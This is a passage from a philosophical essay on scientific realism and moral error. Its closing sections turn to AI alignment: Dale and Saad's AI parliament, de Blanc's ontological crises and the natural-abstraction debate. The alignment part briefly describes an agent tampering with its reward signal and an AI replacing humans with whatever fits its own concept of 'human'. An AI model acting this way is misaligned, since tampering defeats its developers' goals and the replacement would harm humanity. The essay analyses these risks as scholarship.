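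Historians may not be able to settle such disputes. Kinzel argues in *Pluralism in Historiography* that the standards all historians accept are sometimes too weak to decide between rival accounts of an episode, while stronger standards tend to favour one side's philosophy. Cañas (2025) replies in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* that basic standards of historical adequacy are strong enough to settle what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black thought about the materiality of heat. Even if historians can establish what these two men thought, two scientists are a small sample.

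### Stanford's objection

Stanford's main objection would apply even if Psillos were right about caloric. A realist compares the caloric theory with present physics to find out which parts were true. She also uses present physics, as the account of how gases and engines really work, to find out which parts produced the theory's successes. She then reports that the two sets of parts coincide, but they probably would have coincided even if present physics were badly wrong, because she used it to identify both.

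A realist may pick out the parts of a past theory that agree with current theory, and then use those parts to explain the past theory's success. They could do this whichever theory had replaced it.

The objection is a little too strong, because logic can show that an assumption is unnecessary, though people usually learn which assumptions to check from hindsight. A careful reader in Laplace's time could have noticed that the total heat in a gas never appears in the derivation of the speed of sound. It is harder to say the same about Carnot. The table above compares engines that do equal work because the two accounts then agree in the last row, and someone who had never heard of Clausius's account would have had no reason to choose that comparison.

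Stanford therefore asks for criteria that scientists could have applied at the time, and argues that their own judgment does not supply any. Maxwell ended his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* by insisting that energy travelling from one body to another must be in some "medium or substance" on the way. Psillos says that the ether never had to be a mechanical medium to carry light, but Maxwell thought it did. Weismann called it "inevitable" that different cells receive different hereditary material, because he could not see how else they could come to differ. Biologists now think that nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes and differ in which genes are active. Stanford thinks such cases support a new pessimistic induction about our ability to tell which parts of a successful theory are needed for its success.

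But the scientists in his examples, Lavoisier, Maxwell and Weismann, all thought something was necessary when it was not, and all failed to imagine an alternative. None of them dismissed something as unnecessary that later proved true and important. So when the scientists who use a theory call part of it idle, there may be good reason to leave that part out. The parts they call indispensable will still include some that later scientists abandon.

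### Is structure easier to recognize?

Structural realism seems to offer a rule that needs no hindsight, because anyone can identify a theory's equations as soon as it is published. In 1873, a structural realist could have rightly believed Maxwell's equations and suspended judgment about the medium.

Her contemporaries would have questioned the separation. Sound is a motion of air and ripples are a motion of water, so a wave without a medium made no sense to most physicists. They could have described the link between a wave and its medium as a relation, and therefore part of the structure. Stanford doubts that anyone can reliably separate structural claims from claims about the nature of things, even in present theories.

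If structure means only equations, the boundary is clear, but the rule also picks out equations that did not last. Ether physicists, for example, had an equation predicting that someone following a beam of light through the ether at speed v would measure the light's speed as c − v. Michelson and Edward Morley looked for such a difference in speed in 1887 and did not find it. A structural realist can reasonably answer that this equation had no novel successes. But she is then choosing among equations by tracing successes back to them, which is the selective method, so Stanford's objection applies to her too.

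Mark Newman similarly objects that only after a theory has been replaced do structural realists identify which of its structure we should have believed. Following Jarrett Leplin, he adds that for some theories, we cannot isolate the parts responsible for their success. For example, physicists cannot separate out a single quark to check what it contributes.

Even when an equation survives, it may not describe anything important in the new theory. Stanford's example is Francis Galton's law of ancestral heredity, the most successful part of his theory of the stirp. Galton held that every ancestor contributes directly to a child's hereditary material, in shares that shrink with each generation back.

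| Ancestor | Share in Galton's law | Average share of genes in modern genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each grandparent | 1/16 | 1/4, all of it through a parent |
| Each great-grandparent | 1/64 | 1/8, all of it through a parent |

Galton's law divides inheritance among all of an individual's ancestors, with shares that add up to one, whereas in modern genetics the two parents account for everything. Yet the law still describes statistically how continuously varying traits, such as height, are distributed on average in a population that mates freely and is not under selection. Geneticists can recover the law, but they do not think it reveals how inheritance works. Stanford concludes that the structural realist can promise only that successful equations will be recoverable "in some way, somewhere, somehow".

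Height is very different from the subjects of fundamental physics, and Worrall could say that Galton's law summarized measurements and predicted nothing as surprising as the bright spot. But in 1897, someone who believed in the stirp would have had trouble seeing why its central equation was less secure than Fresnel's.

In *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, Votsis and Schurz (2012) argue that the caloric theory supports structural realism. They break the concepts of the caloric theory and its successor, the kinetic theory, into attributes and their possible values, then compare what each theory needs for two of the caloric theory's successes. The method makes the comparison easier to check, but it requires knowing the later theory, so it cannot show which parts of the kinetic theory will survive the next revolution.

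### Tests that can be applied today

Some physicists expect the simplest and most basic principles of a theory to last. Researchers on the foundations of quantum mechanics, for instance, try to derive the theory from a few natural-looking principles that they hope will guide future theories. Adlam (2022) points out in *Operational Theories as Structural Realism* that revolutions have often overthrown such principles. Before Einstein, hardly anyone would have doubted that parallel rays of light never meet. Physicists also disagree about which principles look basic, so she thinks anyone who expects a principle to survive has to explain why.

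Mark Newman suggests using many signs of a good theory at once, including novel predictions, a known causal mechanism, simplicity and the unification of different phenomena. He would weight each sign by how reliable it has been in a particular science. Every one of them has been misleading at some point. Newton's theory of gravitation unified motion in the heavens and on earth, and Fresnel's theory of light predicted the bright spot, yet both theories were later replaced. A combination of signs may well do better, but a historian has to set the weights from past cases, so the method still depends on hindsight.

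In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Peter Vickers (2013) offers what he calls a recipe for identifying at least some of a theory's working and idle parts in advance, with less reliance on hindsight. It involves taking each assumption in a derivation and looking for a weaker one that it implies and that is enough for the derivation. Whatever the stronger assumption adds is idle. Laplace, for example, assumed that compression squeezes latent caloric out of air. This implies that air warms up when someone compresses it and no heat escapes, and deriving the speed of sound requires only this weaker claim. Anyone in 1820 could have replaced the stronger assumption with the weaker one. Saatsi's derivation of Fresnel's equation uses much the same strategy, though Saatsi had the advantage of knowing Maxwell's theory.

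The recipe is better at finding idle parts than working ones, because a person who has weakened an assumption as far as she can does not know whether someone else could weaken it further. The selective method removes caloric as a counterexample, but it leaves the realist with hardly more to believe than an empiricist already believes. After the weakening, Laplace's derivation is about pressure, density, temperature and quantities of heat, all of which experimenters measured with fairly ordinary equipment. Van Fraassen could accept nearly all of it. Fresnel is a more useful example for the realist, because his weakened assumptions still describe something nobody can see.

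Vickers later proposed a test based on scientific consensus rather than derivations. He argues that a claim is likely to last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. The test is easy to apply because one can ask the scientists.

The ether is an obvious worry, since nearly every physicist of Maxwell's generation believed in it. A defender can reply that there were few physicists then and most were European men with similar training, so their community does not qualify. This reply leaves the test with a short track record, because communities that do qualify have existed for only a few decades and the claims they agree on have had little time to fail. The test is also more useful for a claim such as "a virus causes measles" than for the theories structural realists mostly discuss, such as quantum mechanics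 and general relativity, which physicists use every day without agreeing that either is final.

### Structure without selection

A structural realist could also stop trying to pick out the lasting parts in advance, as the title of Ladyman's *Structure not Selection* (2021) suggests. On this view, structural realism is a claim about science as a whole. Later theories will recover the relations that made earlier ones successful, including what those relations imply about untested cases, but no one can say beforehand which of a theory's relations these are or what form they will take. A physicist in 1900 could have been confident that much of Newton's structure would survive without guessing that absolute simultaneity would be abandoned.

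Stanford's demand for a criterion does not threaten this view, because its supporters do not claim to have one. They face a different objection, which Stanford raises against Leplin. Leplin infers from a theory's novel predictions that it represents the world with some accuracy, but he does not say how much or in which respects. Stanford replies that almost any theory represents the world with some accuracy. Creationists, for example, divided animals and plants into nearly the same species as modern biologists do.

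The structural claim is stronger than Leplin's, since it requires later scientists to recover relations that account for the old successes, and creationism had few successes to recover. It also has some practical use, because a physicist trying to replace general relativity does not have to know which of its equations are fundamental. Her theory must reproduce all of them wherever experiments have confirmed them. But she cannot use the non-selective view to decide whether to believe that space-time is curved. She would need a reason to think that curvature in particular will survive, and supporters of the view say that nobody can give her one in advance.

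## Whether the argument applies to moral beliefs

People revise their moral beliefs as well as their scientific theories. Aristotle defended slavery, and so did many educated people over the next two thousand years, but almost nobody does now. If these defenders were as sure of their morals as Maxwell's generation was of the ether, past errors may give us as much reason to doubt present moral beliefs as present physics. The question would then be whether anything in a morality lasts as Fresnel's equations have.

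### Williams's two arguments

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western societies, particularly the United States, are probably committing grave wrongs without recognizing them. He defines a moral catastrophe as a serious wrong (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of the society share responsibility.

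Williams's inductive argument is that nearly every other society has had serious moral blind spots. Crusaders and slave-owners often thought well of what they were doing, and he doubts so many people were only pretending. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while crucifying people and keeping slaves. Williams sees no reason to think his own generation is the first without such blind spots. He expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

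His other argument relies on the number of possible moral mistakes rather than on history. A society can be wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, how harshly to punish, how much to give the world's poor, and much else, and on many of these questions it can err in either direction. Suppose you are 95% confident, on each of fifteen such questions, that your society is not making a catastrophic mistake. If the questions are independent, the chance that it is making none of these mistakes is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%.

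The result depends on how the mistakes are related. If they always occurred together, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 95%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 25%. Williams thinks 46% is too high, partly because many possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. The result also depends on the 5% doubt about each question. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each answer can be more than 98% sure of them all. The history of moral error is a reason not to be that sure, so in practice this argument relies partly on the inductive one.

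### Were the errors mostly about facts?

Beckstead (2013) gives a shorter induction in a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future. He argues that people in the past made widespread moral errors, even on matters where they were very confident, so we probably make similar errors. His examples include the treatment of women, slaves, immigrants, prisoners, gay people and animals.

Beckstead stresses that such errors are correlated, and compares them to those of a faulty compass. Taking many readings helps one find north if the compass swings at random around north, but not if someone has set it to swing around another direction. By the same reasoning, the agreement of thousands of slave-owners was little better evidence than the opinion of one. He concludes that moral philosophers should rely less on their intuitions and more on background theory and general standards such as simplicity.

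A common reply is that our ancestors shared our basic values but misapplied them, mostly because they were wrong about facts, and that better information has corrected many of their mistakes. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, for example, attributes much racism and sexism to false beliefs about who was capable of reasoning. This would weaken the induction considerably. It would also help anyone looking for a moral counterpart of structural realism, because the basic values would have persisted while beliefs about the people they applied to changed.

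Beckstead agrees that we should expect less moral error than in the past, but he gives three replies, which he admits are speculative. People often reach a moral judgment by emotion and find reasons for it afterwards, so they can find another excuse when someone disproves the first. We have probably not discovered all the relevant facts. And people can miss facts that are easy to look up. For example, Americans typically believe that about 20% of their government's budget goes on foreign aid, but the true figure is below 1%.

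Smyth argues in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that words such as "human" and "rational" look factual, but that people have often stretched or narrowed them to fit a moral view they already held. Enlightenment philosophers, for example, generally used "human" to mean everyone when they wrote about universal morality, but used it more narrowly when they wrote about racial or sexual equality. Smyth also points out that a fact may justify a belief without causing it. A man who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say that they spread disease, but his desire probably comes from disgust, and he would still want them dead if they turned out to be harmless.

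Smyth concludes that factual error explains some past moral error but not much of it. His evidence is a fairly small number of historical cases, so it does not settle how much of past moral error comes from factual error. But it does show that one cannot simply assume that basic values stayed the same.

### Smyth's puzzle

Smyth's main question is how so many intelligent people missed the equality of men and women for thousands of years, if it is as evident as it now seems.

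Smyth compares this with the case of Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. She says her belief is reliable because human eyesight is. If one person disagrees, that is no problem, since eyesight sometimes fails. But if 10,000 people with normal eyesight think the stick is straight, she can no longer rely on eyesight alone. She needs a fact that explains why they went wrong and she did not. He calls such an explanation a theory of error, and argues that anyone who claims to know moral truths that most people in the past denied must have one.

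He finds that the usual explanations either cover too few cases or apply to us too. Self-interest, class interest and religion certainly influenced past morals. But modern belief in equality also served the interests of lower and middle classes who feared their rulers, and it owes a great deal to the religious doctrine that all souls are equal before God. Some philosophers hold that basic moral truths are self-evident to anyone who understands them. They would have to say that most people in the ancient world could not understand a simple sentence about everyone's welfare counting equally.

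Smyth does not consider that slaves and women once had little chance to argue publicly about how others treated them, while in many countries they or their descendants now can. People harmed by a practice usually know more about the harm than people who benefit from it. This explains some past error, but not all of it, because a slave-owner who knew exactly what his slaves suffered could still think it did not matter.

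### The moral and scientific arguments compared

The table sets Williams's induction beside the pessimistic meta-induction. The comparison is an inference from the two arguments and does not come from Williams.

| Step | Scientific theories | Moral beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What past beliefs had in their favour | Correct predictions, some of them novel | The confidence of the people who held them |
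| What was wrong with them | By present science, their central terms refer to nothing | By present standards, they permitted grave wrongs |
| Why the present is similar | Present theories succeed in the same way | Present people are confident in the same way |
| What follows | Most present theories are probably false about what exists | At least one present practice is probably a grave wrong |

The most important difference, in the first row, is that ethics has no agreed counterpart of a novel prediction such as Fresnel's bright spot. A moral theory can have surprising consequences, but no measurement will decide whether to accept the consequence or reject the theory. So the no-miracles argument, which gives structural realists their reason to believe that what survives is true, has no clear moral version, and the long survival of a moral principle shows only that people kept it.

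According to Smyth, moral realists such as Peter Railton and David Copp think that false moral beliefs tend to disrupt a society, so that societies with truer beliefs tend to replace it. Smyth objects that societies with slavery, torture and the subjection of women lasted for thousands of years. If a morality's success is measured by stability, those societies pose roughly the same problem for moral realism as the ether does for scientific realism, because they succeeded with false moral beliefs.

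*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, by Huemer, comes closest to a moral no-miracles argument. Huemer argues that values have become more liberal throughout human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. But this explains an already known trend, and many scientific realists no longer rely on successes of that kind. Growing wealth, trade and literacy might also explain the trend. A moral realist would have to show that they do not, or that they made values more liberal by helping people see the moral truth.

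In the second row, both arguments judge the past by present standards. A physicist can at least point to measurements that the new theory gets right and the old one got wrong. She can also use the new theory to explain why the old one worked as well as it did, whereas past moral error has no agreed explanation, which is Smyth's puzzle. Still, we don't need to say who was right to make the moral induction. Roman and modern views of slavery cannot both be correct, so if there is a correct view, at least one of these societies was confident and badly wrong.

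The third row is less favourable to optimists in ethics than in science. Fahrbach could cite a century in which the best scientific theories had been stable, but Williams's examples of moral change include some within living memory. Williams also avoids Lange's turnover fallacy, because his premise is that nearly every society had serious blind spots, not just that people have discarded many moral beliefs. His conclusion is more modest than the pessimist's about science, since a single grave wrong would make it true.

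### Realists, constructivists and relativists

Williams writes as a moral realist, someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes. For a realist, the history of moral belief is one of error and perhaps gradual correction. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes how the realist Michael Smith takes encouragement from past disagreements that ended partly through moral argument. It also stresses that any such appeal must rest on the actual history of how people came to agree. If they were conquered or converted by force, their agreement is poor evidence of truth.

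Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable process of reflection would produce from people's own values. On this view, a slave-owner was mistaken only if he would have rejected slavery after correcting his factual beliefs and making his values consistent. Sharon Street, who defends a view of this kind, thinks it will lead to mostly familiar moral conclusions. Smyth doubts this because he sees little evidence that past people were less consistent than we are. Someone who sincerely valued conquest might reflect for a long time and still value it. Beckstead thinks that failing to make sense of serious past error would count against such a theory.

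Relativists hold that moral truth depends on a culture or a person. On the simplest version, the ancient Babylonians who drowned women for adultery were right by the only standards that applied to them. The history of moral beliefs would then contain much change but hardly any error, and the induction would lack the past failures it needs. Few relativists accept this version. Most tie moral truth to what a culture or a person would value after some correction, so they too have past errors to explain. A relativist who does accept the simplest version can still predict that later people will reject present morals, but she will deny that this makes present morals wrong.

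### Formal demands

If some part of morality lasts, the closest counterpart of an equation would be a formal rule, such as treating like cases alike. The rule is useful in argument. In Peter Singer's example, a person would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but gives nothing to save a starving child far away. If distance makes no moral difference, she is treating like cases differently and has to change her mind about one of them.

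But someone who thinks distance does matter is being consistent. Smyth notes that in many past societies, being from "around here" was a morally relevant fact about a person. A slave-owner can also treat like cases alike if he thinks free and enslaved people are not alike. The rule has little effect until someone specifies which differences count, and people have disagreed about that.

Philosophers who work on "consequentializing" have shown how different two moralities of the same form can be. Consequentialism is the view that one should always bring about the best outcome. It seems to conflict with the view that you should not break a promise even to stop five other people from breaking theirs, because five broken promises look worse than one. James Dreier in 1993, and later Douglas Portmore, described how to remove the conflict:

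1. Rank outcomes separately for each person.
2. In your ranking, put the outcome in which you break your promise below the outcome in which five other people break theirs.
3. Tell each person to bring about the best outcome according to their own ranking.

The last instruction now forbids you to break your promise. The same method works for most moralities, because whatever makes an action wrong can also make its outcome rank lower. It even works for a slave-owner's morality, if we rank outcomes by the masters' interests. Because "Bring about the best outcome" fits almost any morality, it could survive almost any moral revolution.

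This resembles Newman's objection that a purely structural claim is true of any collection with enough members, though the comparison is an inference and is not exact. Campbell Brown showed in 2011 that some moralities do not fit the form. Suppose a theory implies that every action open to a person in a certain situation is wrong. No ranking can reproduce that verdict, because at least one of a few actions must be the best or tied for best. However, the form does not exclude moralities that permit slavery.

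### A concern that widens

In 1869 the Irish historian William Lecky described moral progress as a widening circle that takes in the family, then a class, a nation, all of humanity and finally animals. Singer developed the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). The idea has definite content, unlike a formal demand. It also somewhat resembles limit correspondence, although neither writer makes that comparison. A Roman rule against flogging citizens without a trial survives as a special case of a rule that protects everyone, much as Newton's formula for kinetic energy survives as the low-speed case of Einstein's.

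People have even used the idea to predict moral change. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the French had already discovered that the colour of a person's skin is no reason to abandon them to a tormentor, and suggested that animals might one day gain similar protection. Many countries have since passed laws against cruelty to animals. But Bentham foresaw what people would come to believe, which is no evidence that those beliefs are right, whereas the bright spot was evidence about light itself.

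The circle of moral concern has also narrowed in places. Secular people no longer accept the duties to gods and dead ancestors that many societies recognized. A modern reader who says that gods and the dead never belonged in the circle is using present beliefs to decide which changes count, just as realists used present physics to identify the parts of the caloric theory that explained its success.

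The idea of widening the moral circle also gives no guidance on where to stop. Williams points out that if fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, the catastrophe may instead be the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year. And if neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, women who give up careers and plans because of an unintended pregnancy may be bearing a burden their culture wrongly taught them to accept. Advice to widen the circle favours including both fetuses and pigs, but gives no reason to think either belongs in it.

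Some moral changes have little to do with whose interests count. Medieval Christians condemned lending money at interest, and most people now accept it, but that change didn't require counting the interests of more or fewer people. Moral concern has tended to widen over the last few centuries, but this accounts for only some of the changes in moral belief.

### Methods of revision

People might instead keep their methods of revising moral views while the views change. Many philosophers, for instance, adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone could keep using this method however often their views changed.

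Laudan's later work gives a reason to doubt that methods are so durable. In *Science and Values* (1984), he argued that theories, methods and aims all change, and that a change in one can be a reason to change another. He was criticizing the idea that scientists settle disputes about theories by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims. For example, once medical researchers learned that a sham treatment can make patients feel better, they stopped telling patients who was getting the real drug. When they learned that a doctor's expectations can also affect the results, they stopped telling the doctors.

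Another of his examples involves the ether. Many of Newton's eighteenth-century followers thought that scientists should avoid hypotheses about unobservable things. But theories of ethers and other invisible fluids explained so much that scientists and philosophers gradually changed the rule to allow such hypotheses if their consequences passed tests.

Laudan thought that such changes usually come one at a time, so scientists can judge each of them by whatever they still agree about. If this is also true of ethics, which is a further inference, every step in the history of morality could have had good reasons behind it even if nothing survived all the steps. Europeans once settled many moral questions by the authority of scripture and the church, and most moral philosophers no longer do. The change took centuries, and people on each side of any dispute usually shared some premises. That kind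 of continuity matters to some extent, but we cannot infer from it which present values will last.

Williams advises societies to protect their ability to revise their views by learning quickly and keeping their laws easy to change. One of his examples is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

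That is a good argument for people who admit they might be wrong, but someone who believes his moral code is infallible will not accept it. Openness to revision is therefore a value too, and a later generation could give it up. Williams also concedes that if a society took extreme measures to speed up moral progress, it might later need to reverse them.

### Doubts about moral beliefs and AI alignment

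People who develop AI systems have to decide which values the systems should act on, so doubts about moral beliefs affect them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss doubts based on the origin of moral beliefs rather than their track record. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

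Dale and Saad claim that anyone working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values, has to deal with such arguments, though they do not claim that the arguments are sound. An argument that undermined all human values would leave developers with no defensible goal. Telling a system to follow the true morality, whatever it is, would not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment.

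Constructivism does not protect moral beliefs from the argument either. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief after full reflection because of what he would learn about its evolutionary origin. According to constructivism, evidence about that origin is then evidence against his belief.

An AI system might also encounter a debunking argument after its training and change its values in response. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant ideas from the training data, since they are scattered throughout it. Training a system to reject every such argument could make it ignore a good one, while training it to accept them all could quickly make it dangerous. Dale and Saad think it is better for a system to change its values too little than too much. They compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead, who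 can recover from most mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys her future.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. One member might be a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, while another believes in strict duties and a third follows common-sense morality. An argument that misleads one of them will probably not mislead all of them, so the parliament will usually respond to a bad argument by doing nothing. Unlike a system that gives each moral view a weight and chooses the action with the best weighted score, the parliament lets a few members block an action that scores well. Dale and Saad sketch a test in which three copies of the language model GPT-4 vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, but they do not report running it.

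Agreement is much less reassuring if the members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three systems wrongly approves one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will approve only one in a thousand, but if they have learned the same bias from the same texts, they could all approve the same one in ten. Beckstead's compass suggests that shared errors are the ones to worry about. Developers could train copies of a single model to argue like different philosophers without removing a blind spot that all those philosophers share.

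The proposal also assumes that waiting is safer than acting. Dale and Saad accept that this is false in some settings, such as combat and highway driving. If Williams is right, it may be false much more often, because some of the catastrophes he considers are failures to help people. An AI parliament that waited for agreement would let such a wrong continue as long as its members disagreed about whether it was wrong.

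## Restating a goal when the model of the world is replaced

People can keep a goal after giving up the terms in which they stated it. Suppose an eighteenth-century hospital founder believed that breathing fills the air with phlogiston, and left money to keep the wards free of it. Her trustees today would find no phlogiston to remove. They would probably spend the money on ventilation, because they know she wanted the patients to be able to breathe.

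An AI system might have less to guide it in restating a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent faces an ontological crisis, because its goal has no definite meaning until someone restates it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats such crises as part of the wider problem that models at different levels of detail do not correspond perfectly.

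One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that pursues only a signal may tamper with it.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc gives the agent an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states that the agent cannot see directly. When the agent acts, the world moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The actions and readings are the same in both models. The programmers have assigned a worth to each old state but not to the new ones. The method then goes like this:

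1. Draw up a map, φ, that gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states.
2. Draw up another map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It does not have to be an exact inverse.
3. Make each model imitate the other. Start from a new state, translate it into old states, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. Then do the same starting from an old state.
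4. Add up the differences between these predictions and each model's own, including predictions of sensor readings, and adjust both maps until the total is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average worth of the old states it maps to, weighted by the probabilities.

He measures each difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they come apart. If a model is certain of an outcome and the translated prediction gives that outcome a 90% chance, D is about 0.11. If the translated prediction gives it only 50%, D is about 0.69. The quantity to minimize is

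Σ [D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where T contains a model's probabilities of moving between states, A contains its probabilities for sensor readings, 0 marks the old model and 1 the new, and the sum runs over the possible actions. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's explanation, because the matrices in his printed formula have sizes that do not match.)

As an example of the last step, suppose old state A is worth 1 and old state B is worth 0. A new state that corresponds half to A and half to B is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

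De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one, but then it learns that there are five. De Blanc ran a simple search for good maps between the two models ten times from random starting points. The table shows the best map found and how much each of the five squares is worth under the agent's actual goal and under a different goal that de Blanc does not consider.

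| New square | Corresponds to | Worth if the goal was the right end | Worth if the goal was the old second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old square 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Old squares 2 and 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old square 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Old square 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect, but this goal is easy to translate because the sensors identify the right end in both models. The map between the models is much worse in the middle. In the new model, an agent that steps right from the middle square is certain to reach square 4. The translated prediction gives square 4 only a 36% chance and the right end a 50% chance. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but for the middle square this returns the same square only 28% of the time.

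It is also unclear what a worth of 0.5 means. Averaging makes sense if the agent is unsure whether it is in A or B. But an agent on the middle square of five may know exactly where it is, and then the 0.5 reflects only how badly the old model describes that square. Suppose an old medical model has only the states "alive" and "dead", and a new one adds a state in which a machine keeps the heart beating after the brain has died. If the new state matched each old one equally well, the method would rate it as highly as an even chance of full survival. Some people might agree with that rating, but hardly anyone would reach it by averaging.

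De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also does not cover models with continuous states, or an agent that gets new sensors. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. The hospital trustees do this by asking what the founder cared about.

### States that structure cannot tell apart

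De Blanc wants the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. This creates a problem when the old model is symmetrical.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. An agent can turn the coin over or leave it alone, but it can never look at the coin, and its sensor reading is always the same. In its old model, the coin is in state A, worth 1, or state B, worth 0, and turning the coin switches the state. A new model describes the coin in other terms but also has two states, C and D, that behave the same way. Matching C with A and D with B fits perfectly, but so does matching C with B and D with A. The agent should want C under the first matching and D under the second, and the method gives no reason to prefer either. Matching each new state half with A and half with B would treat C and D equally, but it fits worse because it cannot predict what turning the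 coin does.

De Blanc does not discuss such a case, so the limit is an inference from his method. It parallels Newman's objection that someone who knows only the structure of some unobservable things knows almost nothing about them. In both cases the pattern fits more than one assignment, and something other than the pattern has to determine which one was meant.

The problem is limited, because if swapping two states leaves the whole pattern unchanged, it also leaves every sensor reading unchanged, and the agent could never have told the two states apart. But people care about some differences they may be unable to detect, such as whether an animal that behaves as if it is in pain actually feels any. New sensors and motors would put more goals at risk. The corridor agent can identify the right-hand end because both models use the same readings and actions. Without that link, the corridor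 matches its mirror image, and the agent might walk to the left-hand end.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a later definition that avoids the ambiguity by comparing descriptions event by event. It defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns one description of events into another and gives the right result for every event. Knowing that the coin was in state A on an occasion when the new model puts it in C would resolve the ambiguity, but structure alone does not provide that knowledge.

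In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent instead learns its model first and then looks in it for whatever fits a description of the goal. In one example, the goal is worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to find something in its model that fits "John Smith" and something that fits "healthy". The paper acknowledges that a description may fit nothing. The description "free of phlogiston" would have this problem.

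### Would different minds form the same concepts?

Restating a goal would be much easier if its concepts were likely to appear in any good model of the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that this is true of many human concepts. He starts from the idea that only a small part of the information about most systems matters to anything far away. He thinks that human concepts mostly summarize that part, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same summaries.

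Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice's concept of temperature meets two conditions:

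- Mediation: once she knows the temperature, the details of one region tell her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: she can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Suppose Bob's concept also satisfies mediation, whatever else it contains. It must then capture everything the two regions have in common. This includes the temperature, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's concept can work out the value of Alice's. The converse also holds. Bob could use the complete state of one region as his concept, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can calculate her concept from that region alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, so do both results.

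If this is right, de Blanc's opening example is fairly hopeful, because temperature is the kind of concept that should survive the move to quantum physics. Other concepts may not. A die's bias accounts for everything that two batches of rolls have in common, but nobody can work out the exact bias from one batch. Wentworth and Lorell note that for some sets of observations no variable meets both conditions, even approximately. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observations, whereas scientists often replace a theory because its predictions were wrong. Nobody has shown that concepts such as fairness or cruelty meet the conditions.

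Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects much less overlap between human and AI concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to this point and quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If human concepts have no faithful translation inside such a system, it cannot reliably follow instructions that depend on them. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would act on its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted that concept but took fewer resources. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20%.

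In a milder comment on the post, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, since the concept helps to predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the workings of the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, because what is easy depends on who is trying, and he thinks human values also depend heavily on the mind that holds them. Lucius Bushnaq replied that an AI that predicts people would still need a concept of the values they profess, because people use those values to describe themselves and the description affects what they do. That is a good reason to expect an AI to have the concept, but not to expect it to share the values, since a historian can understand the crusaders' values without holding them.

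### Tests on neural networks

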